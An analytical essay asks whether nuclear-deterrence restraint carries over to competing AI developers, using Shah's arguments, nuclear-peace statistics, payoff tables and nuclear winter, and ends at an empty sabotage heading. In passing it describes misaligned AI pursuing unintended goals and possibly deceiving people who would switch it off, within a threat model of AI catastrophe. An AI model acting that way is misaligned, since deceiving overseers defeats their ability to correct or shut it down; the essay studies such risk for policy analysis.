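# Nuclear-armed states and competing AI developers: does restraint under a shared downside carry over?

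## The argument from nuclear restraint to AI developers

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, though several hostile states have had them for decades. A common explanation is that a nuclear war would have ruined the state that started it. Companies and governments now compete to build advanced artificial intelligence, and some researchers believe that a bad enough failure of such a system would kill its makers along with everyone else. If the prospect of shared ruin restrained nuclear states, the resemblance suggests that it should restrain AI developers too. But states raced to build nuclear weapons in the first place, which suggests that AI developers may also race to build advanced systems.

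Both arguments depend on a shared downside, a loss that falls on every competitor, including the one whose action caused it. In AI, the competitors are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their shared downside is an AI catastrophe, in which people lose control of an AI system, or it fails, on a scale that harms every developer and the public. One possible cause is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The standard example is a system built to make paperclips that keeps making them at humanity's expense. Unlike a program with an ordinary bug, which does its job badly, a misaligned system might do the wrong job very well and might deceive people who would otherwise switch it off.

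The hopeful argument has five steps:

1. A nuclear war would have brought enormous harm on every nuclear-armed rival, including the one that began it.
2. Nuclear rivals held back because of that prospect.
3. An AI catastrophe would harm every frontier developer, including the one whose system caused it.
4. So frontier developers will also hold back from steps that risk an AI catastrophe.
5. They will hold back even when they are many, because each of them faces the same loss.

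Steps 1 and 3 only describe losses. Step 2 is a claim about causes, which is much harder to establish because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the threat of retaliation. Step 4 applies that cause to a different kind of actor doing a different kind of thing. Step 5 goes beyond what the nuclear record alone could support, because there have only ever been a few nuclear-armed states.

### How nuclear deterrence works

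Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something it might otherwise do. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that an adversary may hold back because its objectives seem to require too much sacrifice or seem too uncertain, or because it fears the penalties. Deterrence by punishment relies on that fear by threatening to penalize an actor if it takes a particular step.

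Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker. Suppose a country keeps all its missiles in silos at known locations, and its enemy can destroy every silo in a single attack. The country can threaten to retaliate, but the enemy knows in advance that it would have nothing left to retaliate with.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. States have gone to great lengths to secure this ability to retaliate. A summary of the same interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, mentions mobile missiles that hide among decoys and in tunnels, deep command bunkers, and arrangements for retaliating even if an attack cuts off the leadership, such as the British "letter of last resort" and the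 Soviet Dead Hand system. An attacker would have to defeat all of these on the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse against the real target.

A country that fires a nuclear missile at a distant enemy suffers because someone on the other side can still fire back. The missile's impact does not itself destroy the country that fired it.

### Shah's case for careful developers

The shared downside was a prominent topic in an August 2019 interview with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he estimated a very roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who now work on the problem for the sake of the long-term future. The estimate covers only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own, so it excludes,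 for instance, a person using AI to kill on purpose. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large. Shah told readers not to rely on it, since he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day.

That number rested less on fear of extinction than on Shah's expectation that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and that researchers would fix the underlying faults instead of patching the surface. The shared downside gave him a reason to expect those repairs, because extinction would be as bad for the institutions building AI as for anyone, so they would be careful. If AI jumped within a week from below human level to vastly above it, he said, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more. So even on Shah's account, developers need warnings and time to act on them, as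 well as the desire to survive.

The following year, a commenter who posts as MichaelA broke Shah's reasoning into three claims: extinction is extremely bad, it is much worse than losing an international competition, and countries and institutions will therefore be strongly inclined to avoid risking it. MichaelA accepted the first claim and a weaker form of the third, but objected to the second. Even if extinction is worse than losing, the people in charge may not see it that way, and most of the harm would fall on others anyway. MichaelA noted that even counting only people alive now, China and India would bear less than half of the harm, and most countries less than 1%.

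This is a good objection to the strong reading of step 4. Self-preservation gives a developer some reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the developer weigh the deaths of eight billion other people. Shah conceded this in his answer to MichaelA, saying that actors will attend to the risk far less than they should and that this was why he worked on the problem. He added that "less than they should" is a relative standard. An altruist would want the risk well below 1%. Shah's own estimate was 10% without extra effort, which is far higher but still makes a good outcome likely. On this exchange, the shared downside supports the conclusion that developers will take some care, but not that they will take enough.

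In the same discussion, beneath Bergal's article, a researcher identified only as DF posted a conversation with Shah that challenged step 5. DF observed that only one person has to be wrong and deploy. The danger grows if a real fix takes much longer than one that only looks adequate. Shah replied that human societies are rather averse to risk, that building such a system would take a lot of computing power, and that nobody had released smallpox. DF then explained that "one person" meant one person in charge of a big team. Shah answered that shareholders, governments, laws and colleagues restrain such people, and that there are few enough of them for others to persuade individually. He did not claim that this ruled out the scenario.

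In the original version of this step, the number of developers makes no difference because each has the same reason to hold back, but Shah's defense relies on the number being small. He has good reason to do so, since developers with the same motive to avoid a mistake may not be equally able to avoid one, and each additional developer is another chance for somebody to misjudge.

### Three conditions for MAD

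Shah brought up nuclear weapons only to reject a comparison that pessimists make, not to support his own argument. His interviewer, Asya Bergal, had asked whether competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Pessimists who expect this can point to nuclear weapons. Governments knew the weapons were dangerous but raced to build them anyway, because they judged that the military advantage outweighed the danger. On this view, AI promises advantages too, so its developers will also race, meaning they will develop it at full speed.

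According to AI Impacts' transcript, Shah found this somewhat untrue. He said a nuclear standoff needs the threat of hurting the other side, whereas destruction caused by AI would also hit its developer. Even if the United States and China each believed that the first to reach human-level AI would win everything, both would take less risk because extinction would be worse than losing. He also doubted that belief, since he expected capabilities to keep improving without a point at which anyone could declare the race won.

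MichaelA found the remark about nuclear weapons confusing, and it is easy to see why. The destruction in MAD is mutual by definition. If "it affects you too" is true of both cases, it looks like a reason to accept the comparison. Shah agreed that he had explained himself badly. In his answer to MichaelA he set out three conditions under which strategies like MAD arise, with the warning that he had just made them up:

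1. At least two actors are rivals.
2. When only one of them deploys a certain technology, that actor comes to no harm and its rival suffers destruction.
3. When both deploy it, both suffer destruction.

Nuclear weapons meet all three. A state that fires at a rival without nuclear weapons is unharmed, while two states that fire at each other are both destroyed. AI accidents fail the second condition. If any developer deploys a sufficiently powerful misaligned system, everyone is destroyed, whether or not a rival deployed one too. Shah explained that he should have said in the interview that deploying a dangerous AI system affects the deployer, whereas deploying a nuclear weapon does not by itself.

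The commenter still doubted that the second condition was central. The United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would destroy it in return, and an AI company would refrain from releasing a misaligned superintelligence because the superintelligence would destroy the company. In both cases the actor holds back because acting would lead to its own destruction, which the commenter considered the key idea of MAD. This is the best statement in the exchange of the link between steps 2 and 4, but the commenter did not offer it as reassurance. If the cases are alike, the commenter reasoned, nuclear history should make people expect safety from AI only to the extent that states handled nuclear weapons safely, and states practiced a good deal of brinkmanship.

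Shah answered with a thought experiment in which AI is useless and its only effect is to endanger the world. Self-harm would deter everyone, as the commenter described, but nobody would build AI in the first place, so there would be nothing to worry about. Rivals race because one of them might gain or survive at the other's expense, which is the second condition. In Shah's view, this condition produced the nuclear race, and the race produced MAD.

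The commenter then suggested that the disagreement was more about the first bomb than the later standoff. Before anyone else had nuclear weapons, the first state to build them could use them without being harmed in return, but no such safe head start exists with a misaligned AI. On this view, the nuclear race is weak evidence that an AI race will happen, though a race, once started, might still produce something like MAD. Shah accepted that summary.

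I think Shah's point is sound when a developer knows its system is misaligned, but real developers would rarely face such a clear choice. More often, they would be deciding whether to deploy a system that is probably safe and would be very profitable if it is. That gamble can give rivals a reason to hurry, even though an accident would harm everyone.

### When evidence transfers

Shah defended his position with a general principle about analogies and an example about the weather. Someone says that it will probably rain today because it rained yesterday. A friend points out that yesterday was cloudy and today is sunny. The first speaker rightly gives up the forecast, because clouds caused yesterday's rain and there are none today. Yesterday's rain was reasonable evidence only until they knew that today's sky was clear.

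The principle implies that evidence of restraint in one setting supports a conclusion about another only if the cause of that restraint is present in both. Shah used the principle against pessimists who infer an AI race from the nuclear race, but it applies equally to optimists who infer AI restraint from nuclear restraint. They have to identify what made nuclear states hold back and show that it also applies to AI developers.

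Whether nuclear restraint carries over to AI developers depends on how one describes its cause. If nuclear states held back because using the weapon would have led to their own destruction, by whatever route, then the same cause applies to any developer who believes an AI catastrophe is a real possibility. If they held back because an identifiable enemy stood ready to punish a deliberate attack, that cause is absent for AI developers, at least for accidents. The phrase "shared downside" fits both descriptions, which is partly why the argument seems stronger than it is.

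The weather example overstates the case in one respect. Rain requires clouds, so a cloudless sky is a reason to predict a dry day, but restraint can have other sources, including law, public pressure and ordinary prudence. If the cause of nuclear restraint turns out to be missing among AI developers, the nuclear record is no longer evidence either way about whether they will hold back.

Critics of the comparison can point to five differences that might break the link:

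- A rival imposes the cost of a nuclear attack on the attacker, whereas a developer's own system would impose the cost of an AI catastrophe.
- Nuclear attack is a deliberate act, whereas a catastrophe from misalignment would be an accident, which is why some people prefer to compare it with the Chernobyl reactor disaster.
- New actors may find it easier to start developing powerful AI than to acquire nuclear weapons.
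- Attribution, which means establishing which actor caused a harm, may be harder for AI than for a nuclear strike.
- Nuclear-armed states broadly agree about what a nuclear war would do to them, whereas AI developers may differ widely over how likely an AI catastrophe is.

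## What eighty years with several nuclear-armed states show

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state for four years after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and there are now nine. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that the nine together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

| State | Entered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test, then the only use in war |
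| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | 1967 | Built a bomb in secret |
| India | 1974 | Tested what it called a peaceful explosive |
| Pakistan | about 1990 | Had a weapon, eight years before its first tests |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and some conflict researchers count India as nuclear-armed only from the late 1980s. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) date Pakistan's arsenal from 1990, though Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998. A tenth state, South Africa, had six warheads and dismantled them in 1989, according to Carl Robichaud's history of nonproliferation in the magazine Asterisk.

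Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, by the United States against Japan, which could not retaliate in kind. This fits the idea that fear of retaliation restrained everyone afterwards. But it is a single case, and its relevance to the present is highly questionable, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have made it surrender by threatening to use them.

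### Waltz and Sagan on numbers

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 onward that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge who would win or hope to win with few losses. Nuclear weapons remove much of that doubt, because leaders can see in advance how a nuclear war would end. Gerchicoff, summarizing the optimists' case, uses Joseph Nye's name for this, the "crystal ball" effect. Waltz added that a small or poor state can deter a large one, because an attacker who suspects that even a few enemy warheads would survive has reason enough not to attack. On this account, each new nuclear-armed state is another country that others dare not attack and another government with reason to be careful. This corresponds to step 5 in the hopeful argument about AI.

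Scott Sagan, Waltz's best-known critic, objected that Waltz treated a state as a single person weighing consequences. In practice, military organizations with their own routines and interests manage the weapons. Sagan argued that officers are more inclined than civilians to think war inevitable and to want it sooner, while the enemy is still weak. Some senior American officers favored attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s for that reason. Sagan also doubted that armed services would build forces able to survive an attack without outside pressure. The US Air Force kept its bombers at exposed bases until civilian analysts pointed out the danger. He worried about weapons accidents too. These tendencies face fewer checks where soldiers run the government or civilians control them only loosely, and Sagan expected many future nuclear states to be like that.

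Both men accepted that a nuclear war would be ruinous for the state that began it, but they disagreed about whether that knowledge governs what organizations do. If Sagan is right, each new actor is another organization that can fail, even when every leader wants to avoid catastrophe. DF's worry that one misguided person might deploy a dangerous AI system was much the same.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. That two nuclear-armed states fought a war counts against the simplest reading of Waltz. But the war stayed small, and India drove the Pakistani forces out without crossing the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir.

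Bailo and Goldsmith compare two scholars' explanations for why India held back at Kargil. Sumit Ganguly inferred that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason, while S. Paul Kapur cited the Indian army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who attributed the decision mainly to concern for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith concluded that the available evidence cannot settle the matter. Sood (2026) is more confident, writing that deterrence "undoubtedly" helped to prevent a full-scale conflict between the two countries. They have been through six militarized crises since 1998, the latest in 2025. Sood may well be right, but the claim is a judgment about what leaders would have done without the weapons, and Ganguly and Kapur disagree about that in the case of Kargil.

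### Counting crises and wars

Nuclear-armed states have never used nuclear weapons against each other, so there are no cases to analyze statistically. Researchers have instead studied whether states fight less with conventional weapons when nuclear weapons could also be used.

In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, Asal and Beardsley (2007) compared the severity of violence in crises between states with the number of participants that had nuclear weapons, using cases from the International Crisis Behavior project. Crises with nuclear-armed participants were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of such participants rose. The pattern held after they controlled for other factors, including the states' non-nuclear strength. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, the jury that gave the article a prize took it as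 support for Waltz.

This is the most direct evidence for the claim that more actors means more restraint, but it concerns the number of nuclear-armed states in a crisis, not the number in the world. If twice as many nuclear-armed states meant half the chance of war in each crisis but twice as many crises, the expected number of wars would stay the same. Asal and Beardsley warned that their findings do not suggest that adding nuclear actors to a crisis can prevent war. In a later study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still working on a bomb had more crises than others, so that period may be dangerous, as Sagan feared.

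*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) studied pairs of states year by year and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Nuclear-armed pairs also seemed more willing to take risks in minor disputes. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. When neither side expects a small fight to turn nuclear, both may feel freer to start one.

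Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, set out the counts in Rauchhaus's data:

| | Pair-years with a war | Pair-years without |
|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear-armed | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Rauchhaus used a regression to estimate how much joint possession of nuclear weapons multiplies the odds of war, but the data contained no wars between nuclear-armed pairs. In that case a smaller multiplier always fits the data better, so there is no best estimate short of zero. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reported that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In a passage quoted by Giles (2013), an econometrician, they said they could reproduce Rauchhaus's result in one statistics package, Stata, but not in another, R. Stata was returning a solution where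 none existed.

Using other methods, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs, and neither more nor less belligerent in minor conflicts. In an earlier account (Bell and Miller 2013), they offered reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons why nuclear-armed states seldom fight each other. A conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most of these states are far apart. They did not rule out that nuclear weapons deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

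Among all other pairs, war broke out about once in every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars, so the chance of seeing none would be roughly 90% even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

Rauchhaus's count of zero wars between nuclear-armed states leaves out Kargil. Including it would make one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate among other pairs. Over the 1,115 nuclear pair-years that Bailo and Goldsmith count up to 2010, one war would still be nearly seven times that rate.

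The standard correction for a zero count does not help much either. It adds half a case to each cell of the table, which gives nuclear pairs, the category with no wars, a rate of war about four and a half times that of other pairs (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, put it at six). In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, Rainey (2016) found that the same correction often produces smaller effects and narrower margins of error than even a highly skeptical researcher's assumptions would. With so few cases, the answer depends heavily on what the researcher assumed beforehand, so Bell and Miller's result should not reassure anyone who thinks the weapons make no difference.

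The comparison group is also a problem because most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. Bailo and Goldsmith question the value of a prediction for a nuclear-armed Botswana and Costa Rica, a pair that counts as much as India and Pakistan when researchers pool all pairs. Nuclear pairs vary too. Of the 44 in their data, 25 had no conflict, including the allies Britain and France. A base rate drawn from real rivals would be much higher than one war in 7,300 pair-years, which would make zero wars more impressive. It would have to be about 27 times higher for 805 pair-years without a war to be surprising at the usual 5% level. A rate that high is easy to believe for pairs like India and Pakistan before they had the bomb, but not for Britain and France.

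Studies that address this objection still reach different conclusions. Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial comparison case for each of three hostile pairs (India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States) by blending other pairs that resembled it before it went nuclear. Only one of the three became more prone to conventional conflict in the way the paradox predicts. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data, allowing more for differences between pairs, and found that nuclear-armed states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflict to the data and found significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states. On balance, the studies make it plausible that nuclear weapons discourage direct attack, at least in some rivalries, but they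 fall far short of showing that the effect grows with the number of nuclear-armed states in the world.

### What a count of zero can rule out

The absence of nuclear use limits how high the hazard can have been, where the hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Suppose the hazard of nuclear use in war is the same every year, *p*, and that years are independent. The chance of getting through 81 years without any is then (1 − *p*)^81. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest hazard that the record does not rule out at the usual 95% level. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this hazard is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

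This is an upper limit, and a much lower annual risk could still be alarming. Martin Hellman, who has written on the risk of deterrence failing, pointed out that at 1% a year, a child born today, with a life expectancy of about 85 years, would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. Yet the chance of going 81 years without nuclear use would be 44% at an annual risk of 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The record so far is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, which gives someone who began with a firm opinion either way little reason to abandon it.

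Counting each state separately seems to give a much tighter limit. The nine states in the table have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of just over 500 years, so the limit is three divided by 500, or 0.6% per state-year.

But those 500 state-years are not independent trials. Britain and France have spent most of their nuclear history allied to the United States, and a war between Washington and Moscow would probably have drawn them in, so their years without nuclear use add little evidence beyond the American ones. The risk is also concentrated in crises. According to the Carnegie Endowment, there have been only a handful since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If there were ten, for example, the record would be compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 26% in each.

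The absence of a war that kills everyone is hard to interpret, because only survivors can examine the record. Consider 1,000 possible histories that begin in 1945 with a 1% annual chance of such a war, and another 1,000 in which the chance is 5%. After 81 years, people are still alive in about 443 of the safer histories and about 16 of the more dangerous ones, and all of them look back on a record with no such war. A survivor might reason that they are probably in the safer group, since most survivors are, but philosophers disagree about whether that inference is sound. The problem is smaller for lesser disasters. A nuclear attack on one city would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of limited nuclear use is better evidence about risk than the absence of a war that kills everyone.

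All of this is weak evidence about a world with twenty nuclear-armed states. If each state added the same independent risk, the 0.6% ceiling would become about 5% a year for nine states and about 11% for twenty. If the risk came from relationships between states, it might grow faster, because nine states form 36 pairs and twenty form 190. If Waltz was right, it might grow more slowly or even shrink. The record doesn't show which of these is correct, because it contains no year with twenty nuclear-armed states, and their number rose while much else changed, as when the Cold War ended. The next eleven might also differ from the current nine, with different enemies and weaker control over their armed forces.

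### Rival explanations of non-use

The hopeful argument about AI depends on fear of retaliation being the reason for nuclear restraint. That fear explains the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but it does less to explain restraint toward enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, though neither opponent had any to retaliate with. Both opponents had nuclear-armed patrons, however, so retaliation was possible. Britain's 1982 war with Argentina is a clearer case because Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor a patron likely to use them on its behalf, although Britain won without needing to use its own.

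Many scholars think a moral norm, often called the nuclear taboo, has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who regard nuclear use as an outrage will avoid it even when nobody can retaliate. Such a norm does not require an outside threat, so AI developers could in principle form one against deploying systems they might lose control of. Robichaud, in Asterisk, hopes for such a norm in AI, but he traces the nuclear taboo to the terrible, visible suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI developers would have to form their norm without a comparable disaster to look back on.

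Alliances explain a different part of the record. Some nuclear-armed states had no quarrel with one another that a bomb could have settled, and American and Soviet protection gave many other countries less reason to want a bomb. To the extent that peace held for these reasons, the lesson for AI is more about the ties between competitors, such as common owners or cooperating governments, than about their fear of catastrophe.

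The world may also have been lucky. The Cuban Missile Crisis and several false alarms could have ended differently, and even with a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the world would get through eighty years without one almost half the time. Fear or moral revulsion could still have lowered the danger without removing it. But whatever part of the record is due to luck gives no reason to expect restraint from AI developers.

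## Retaliation by a rival and harm from one's own system

A nuclear attacker has to fear retaliation, whereas a misaligned AI system would harm its developer without anyone deciding to cause that harm. Two payoff tables show how this difference affects each actor's reasons for restraint.

### Two payoff tables

The numbers in the first table come from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. Each state can retaliate after an attack, but striking first destroys some of the enemy's forces and weakens its retaliation. Each cell gives the row state's payoff first, then its rival's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters here.

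| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

The −2 for a lone attacker comes from the rival's reply. If the rival could not answer, the attacker might come out ahead.

The second table describes an AI system that its developer knows to be misaligned and powerful enough to ruin everyone. A commenter on the essay proposed this game and called it "Doomsday". In this table, −5 stands for ruin.

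| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −5, −5 |
| Deploy | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

In some ways the second table is more reassuring than the first. Nobody gains from causing the disaster, even against a helpless rival. A state that expects a nuclear attack does slightly better by striking first (−4 instead of −5), so a crisis could push two states into a war that neither wants, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy a doomsday system has no such reason to hurry. The punishment is also certain, because the harm from a misaligned system doesn't depend on a leader's decision. After a nuclear attack, a leader whose country is already in ruins might see no point in retaliating.

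But real developers face only a chance of ruin from their own systems, and they may think that chance is small. A nuclear rival works hard to make its retaliation close to certain and to convince its enemy of that, while no opponent works to make harm from misalignment certain or to convince developers that it is.

The essay models this gamble as a race between two rivals to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whoever finishes first either dominates the other or loses control and ruins both. Winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1 and catastrophe is worth −*D*, while *q* is the chance that the first to finish loses control. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*) − *qD* and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better when *q* exceeds 1/(1 + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good,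 the threshold is 10%.

Suppose *q* is 20% and *D* is 9. Building while the rival holds back is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so neither side wants to be the only builder. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6, while joining in is worth −1.8 because it gives an even chance of winning. Each side prefers that nobody builds, but each will build if it expects the other to. Like the nuclear table, this is a Stag Hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

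The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a state can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are one act. A side that waits therefore cannot retaliate, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. The algebra puts the threshold at 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. For most people catastrophe would be far worse than that, so the threshold would be far lower. It might still be high for some of the people in charge. Another commenter pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which makes winning worth a great deal to that person.

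Ash's point about waiting is harder to dismiss. A state that keeps its word while its rival secretly builds AI gets the worst payoff, −2.6, whereas a state deceived about nuclear weapons can still retaliate with its submarines. An agreement between AI developers therefore depends more on each being able to check on the other than a nuclear agreement does.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a bleaker conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more. It argues that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner collects the prize. That conclusion holds only if each side expects the other to build. The winner bears the extinction risk too, so above the threshold a state that expects its rival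 to hold back should do the same.

### The effect of one developer stopping

The essay assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so a second developer adds no risk of its own. That is generous to latecomers, whose systems might also escape control. Suppose instead that each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing an AI catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one developer stops, the total falls by

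(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) − (1 − *p*)^*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The right-hand side is the chance that this developer's system would fail and everyone else's would not. Only in that case does stopping change the outcome. With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| Developers | Total risk | Reduction if one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 3 | 27% | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points |

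A company might give up its project only if doing so cut the risk of catastrophe by at least five percentage points. It would then stop if it were one of three developers but carry on if it were one of ten. If the other nine reason the same way, all ten carry on and the risk stays at 65%. This weakens step 5 of the hopeful argument, because every developer faces the same loss, but each can do less to prevent it as the number of developers grows. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare a race among several powers to a global game of Russian roulette.

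A strike on a rival with a secure second-strike capability is very different. If retaliation is 90% likely, attacking removes 90% of whatever chance the attacker otherwise had of surviving. In quiet times that chance is close to 100%, because the other nuclear states are also holding back, so attacking adds about 90 percentage points to the attacker's risk of destruction, whether the world has two nuclear-armed states or twenty. If a state becomes 80% sure that an enemy is about to destroy it anyway, attacking adds at most 18 points, and may even reduce the danger by destroying some of the enemy's missiles. Nuclear restraint therefore weakens in a crisis. One of ten AI developers is always in a similar position, because the other nine already impose a 61% risk.

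This result depends on its assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- At a *p* of 1%, stopping removes 1 point of risk for a lone developer and 0.91 points for one of ten, so numbers hardly weaken the motive. The weakening is serious only when the total risk is already high.
- Developers use similar methods, so one hidden flaw might make every system fail or none. The total risk would then stay at 10% however many developers there were, but a developer that stopped alone would achieve nothing.
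- If only one of ten developers can win the prize, each one's expected share falls to a tenth, which is a steeper drop than from 10 points to 3.9. On that assumption a crowded field could make stopping more attractive. Models in which developers also choose how fast to go treat this trade-off more fully.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons can also endanger their owner without an enemy attack. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance of this. The calculated risk was below that limit and the test went ahead, so we don't know whether a higher risk would have stopped a wartime weapons program. Still, Compton's limit was more than thirty thousand times stricter than the 10% in the table above.

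Nuclear winter is a longer-running example. Nuclear explosions start fires, and the smoke can rise into the stratosphere, where rain does not wash it out. The smoke blocks sunlight and cools the ground, causing crops to fail. In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues predicted near-darkness and freezing temperatures for up to several months after a nuclear attack. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argued that an attack by Russia or the United States could still be suicidal, even after the arms cuts planned at the time. They expected that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities could push temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age, and that parts of the United States and China would lose about 20% of their harvests for four years.

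If they are right, a large enough nuclear attack would ruin the attacker even if no enemy fired back. That violates Shah's second condition for MAD, that a lone user of the technology comes to no harm. An AI developer whose system fails is in a similar position, so it matters whether nuclear-armed states changed their forces in response to the risk from their own weapons.

It seems that they did not. In *Nuclear winter*, an early RAND Corporation forecast, Romero (1984) expected the danger to constrain strategic planning without radically changing it, with plans to attack cities directly among the first to be dropped. A year later, in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, an official report to Congress, US secretary of defense Weinberger (1985) found existing policy fundamentally sound. He strongly disagreed that the prospect of a climate catastrophe would deter Soviet leaders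 by itself, and warned against lowering the standards of ordinary deterrence in that hope. The total explosive yield of the American stockpile had fallen by nearly three-quarters in about twenty years, but he attributed this mainly to a policy of building more discriminating weapons.

Weinberger had some reason for doubt. One new analysis of wildfires outside cities had found 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than Turco's team assumed, depending on the month. But the government knew about the danger. Records collected by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, include a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food production. President Reagan also called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

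Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, judged that the prospect of nuclear winter has had little or no effect on American nuclear strategy, and that no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of it. They attributed smaller arsenals and lower yields to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, but they found little evidence from the late Cold War to support his claim. Faulkner (2026), in *Long Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning*, assumed that nuclear winter plays no part in decisions.

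Scouras and his coauthors give two reasons for the neglect of nuclear winter. The first is much like the problem of the ten developers. Any major nuclear power could cause a nuclear winter by itself, so no country can rule one out alone, and each has limited reason to make sacrifices. The second is that seeming more worried than the other side may be a disadvantage. If American leaders visibly feared nuclear winter, an enemy might doubt that they would retaliate and feel freer to attack or to push harder in a crisis. Each side therefore benefits if only the other is afraid. Soviet officials publicly accepted the theory at once and used it to criticize American policy, but there is no record that they changed their own policy.

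Nuclear winter does not clearly show whether fear of self-inflicted harm prevents an attack. By 1983 both superpowers already had an overwhelming reason not to attack, because they expected retaliation to ruin them, and the risk to the climate only added another. If either had been able to disarm the other completely, that risk might have been the main deterrent, and nobody knows how its leaders would have weighed it.

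The historical record gives better evidence about precautions. States could have taken cities off their target lists, set weapons to explode at heights that start fewer fires, or stored food. Retaliation gave them no reason to skip these measures, yet there is little sign that nuclear winter led them to take any. This counts against the hopeful argument that restraint carries over, because AI developers usually have to decide how many precautions to take, and much less often whether to do something obviously suicidal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* recommends nuclear winter as a better analogy for AI than nuclear war, on the ground that AI disrupts societies through uncertain chains of effects. Anyone who uses that analogy to argue for restraint should also accept that governments mostly ignored nuclear winter.

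### Sabotage in place of retaliation

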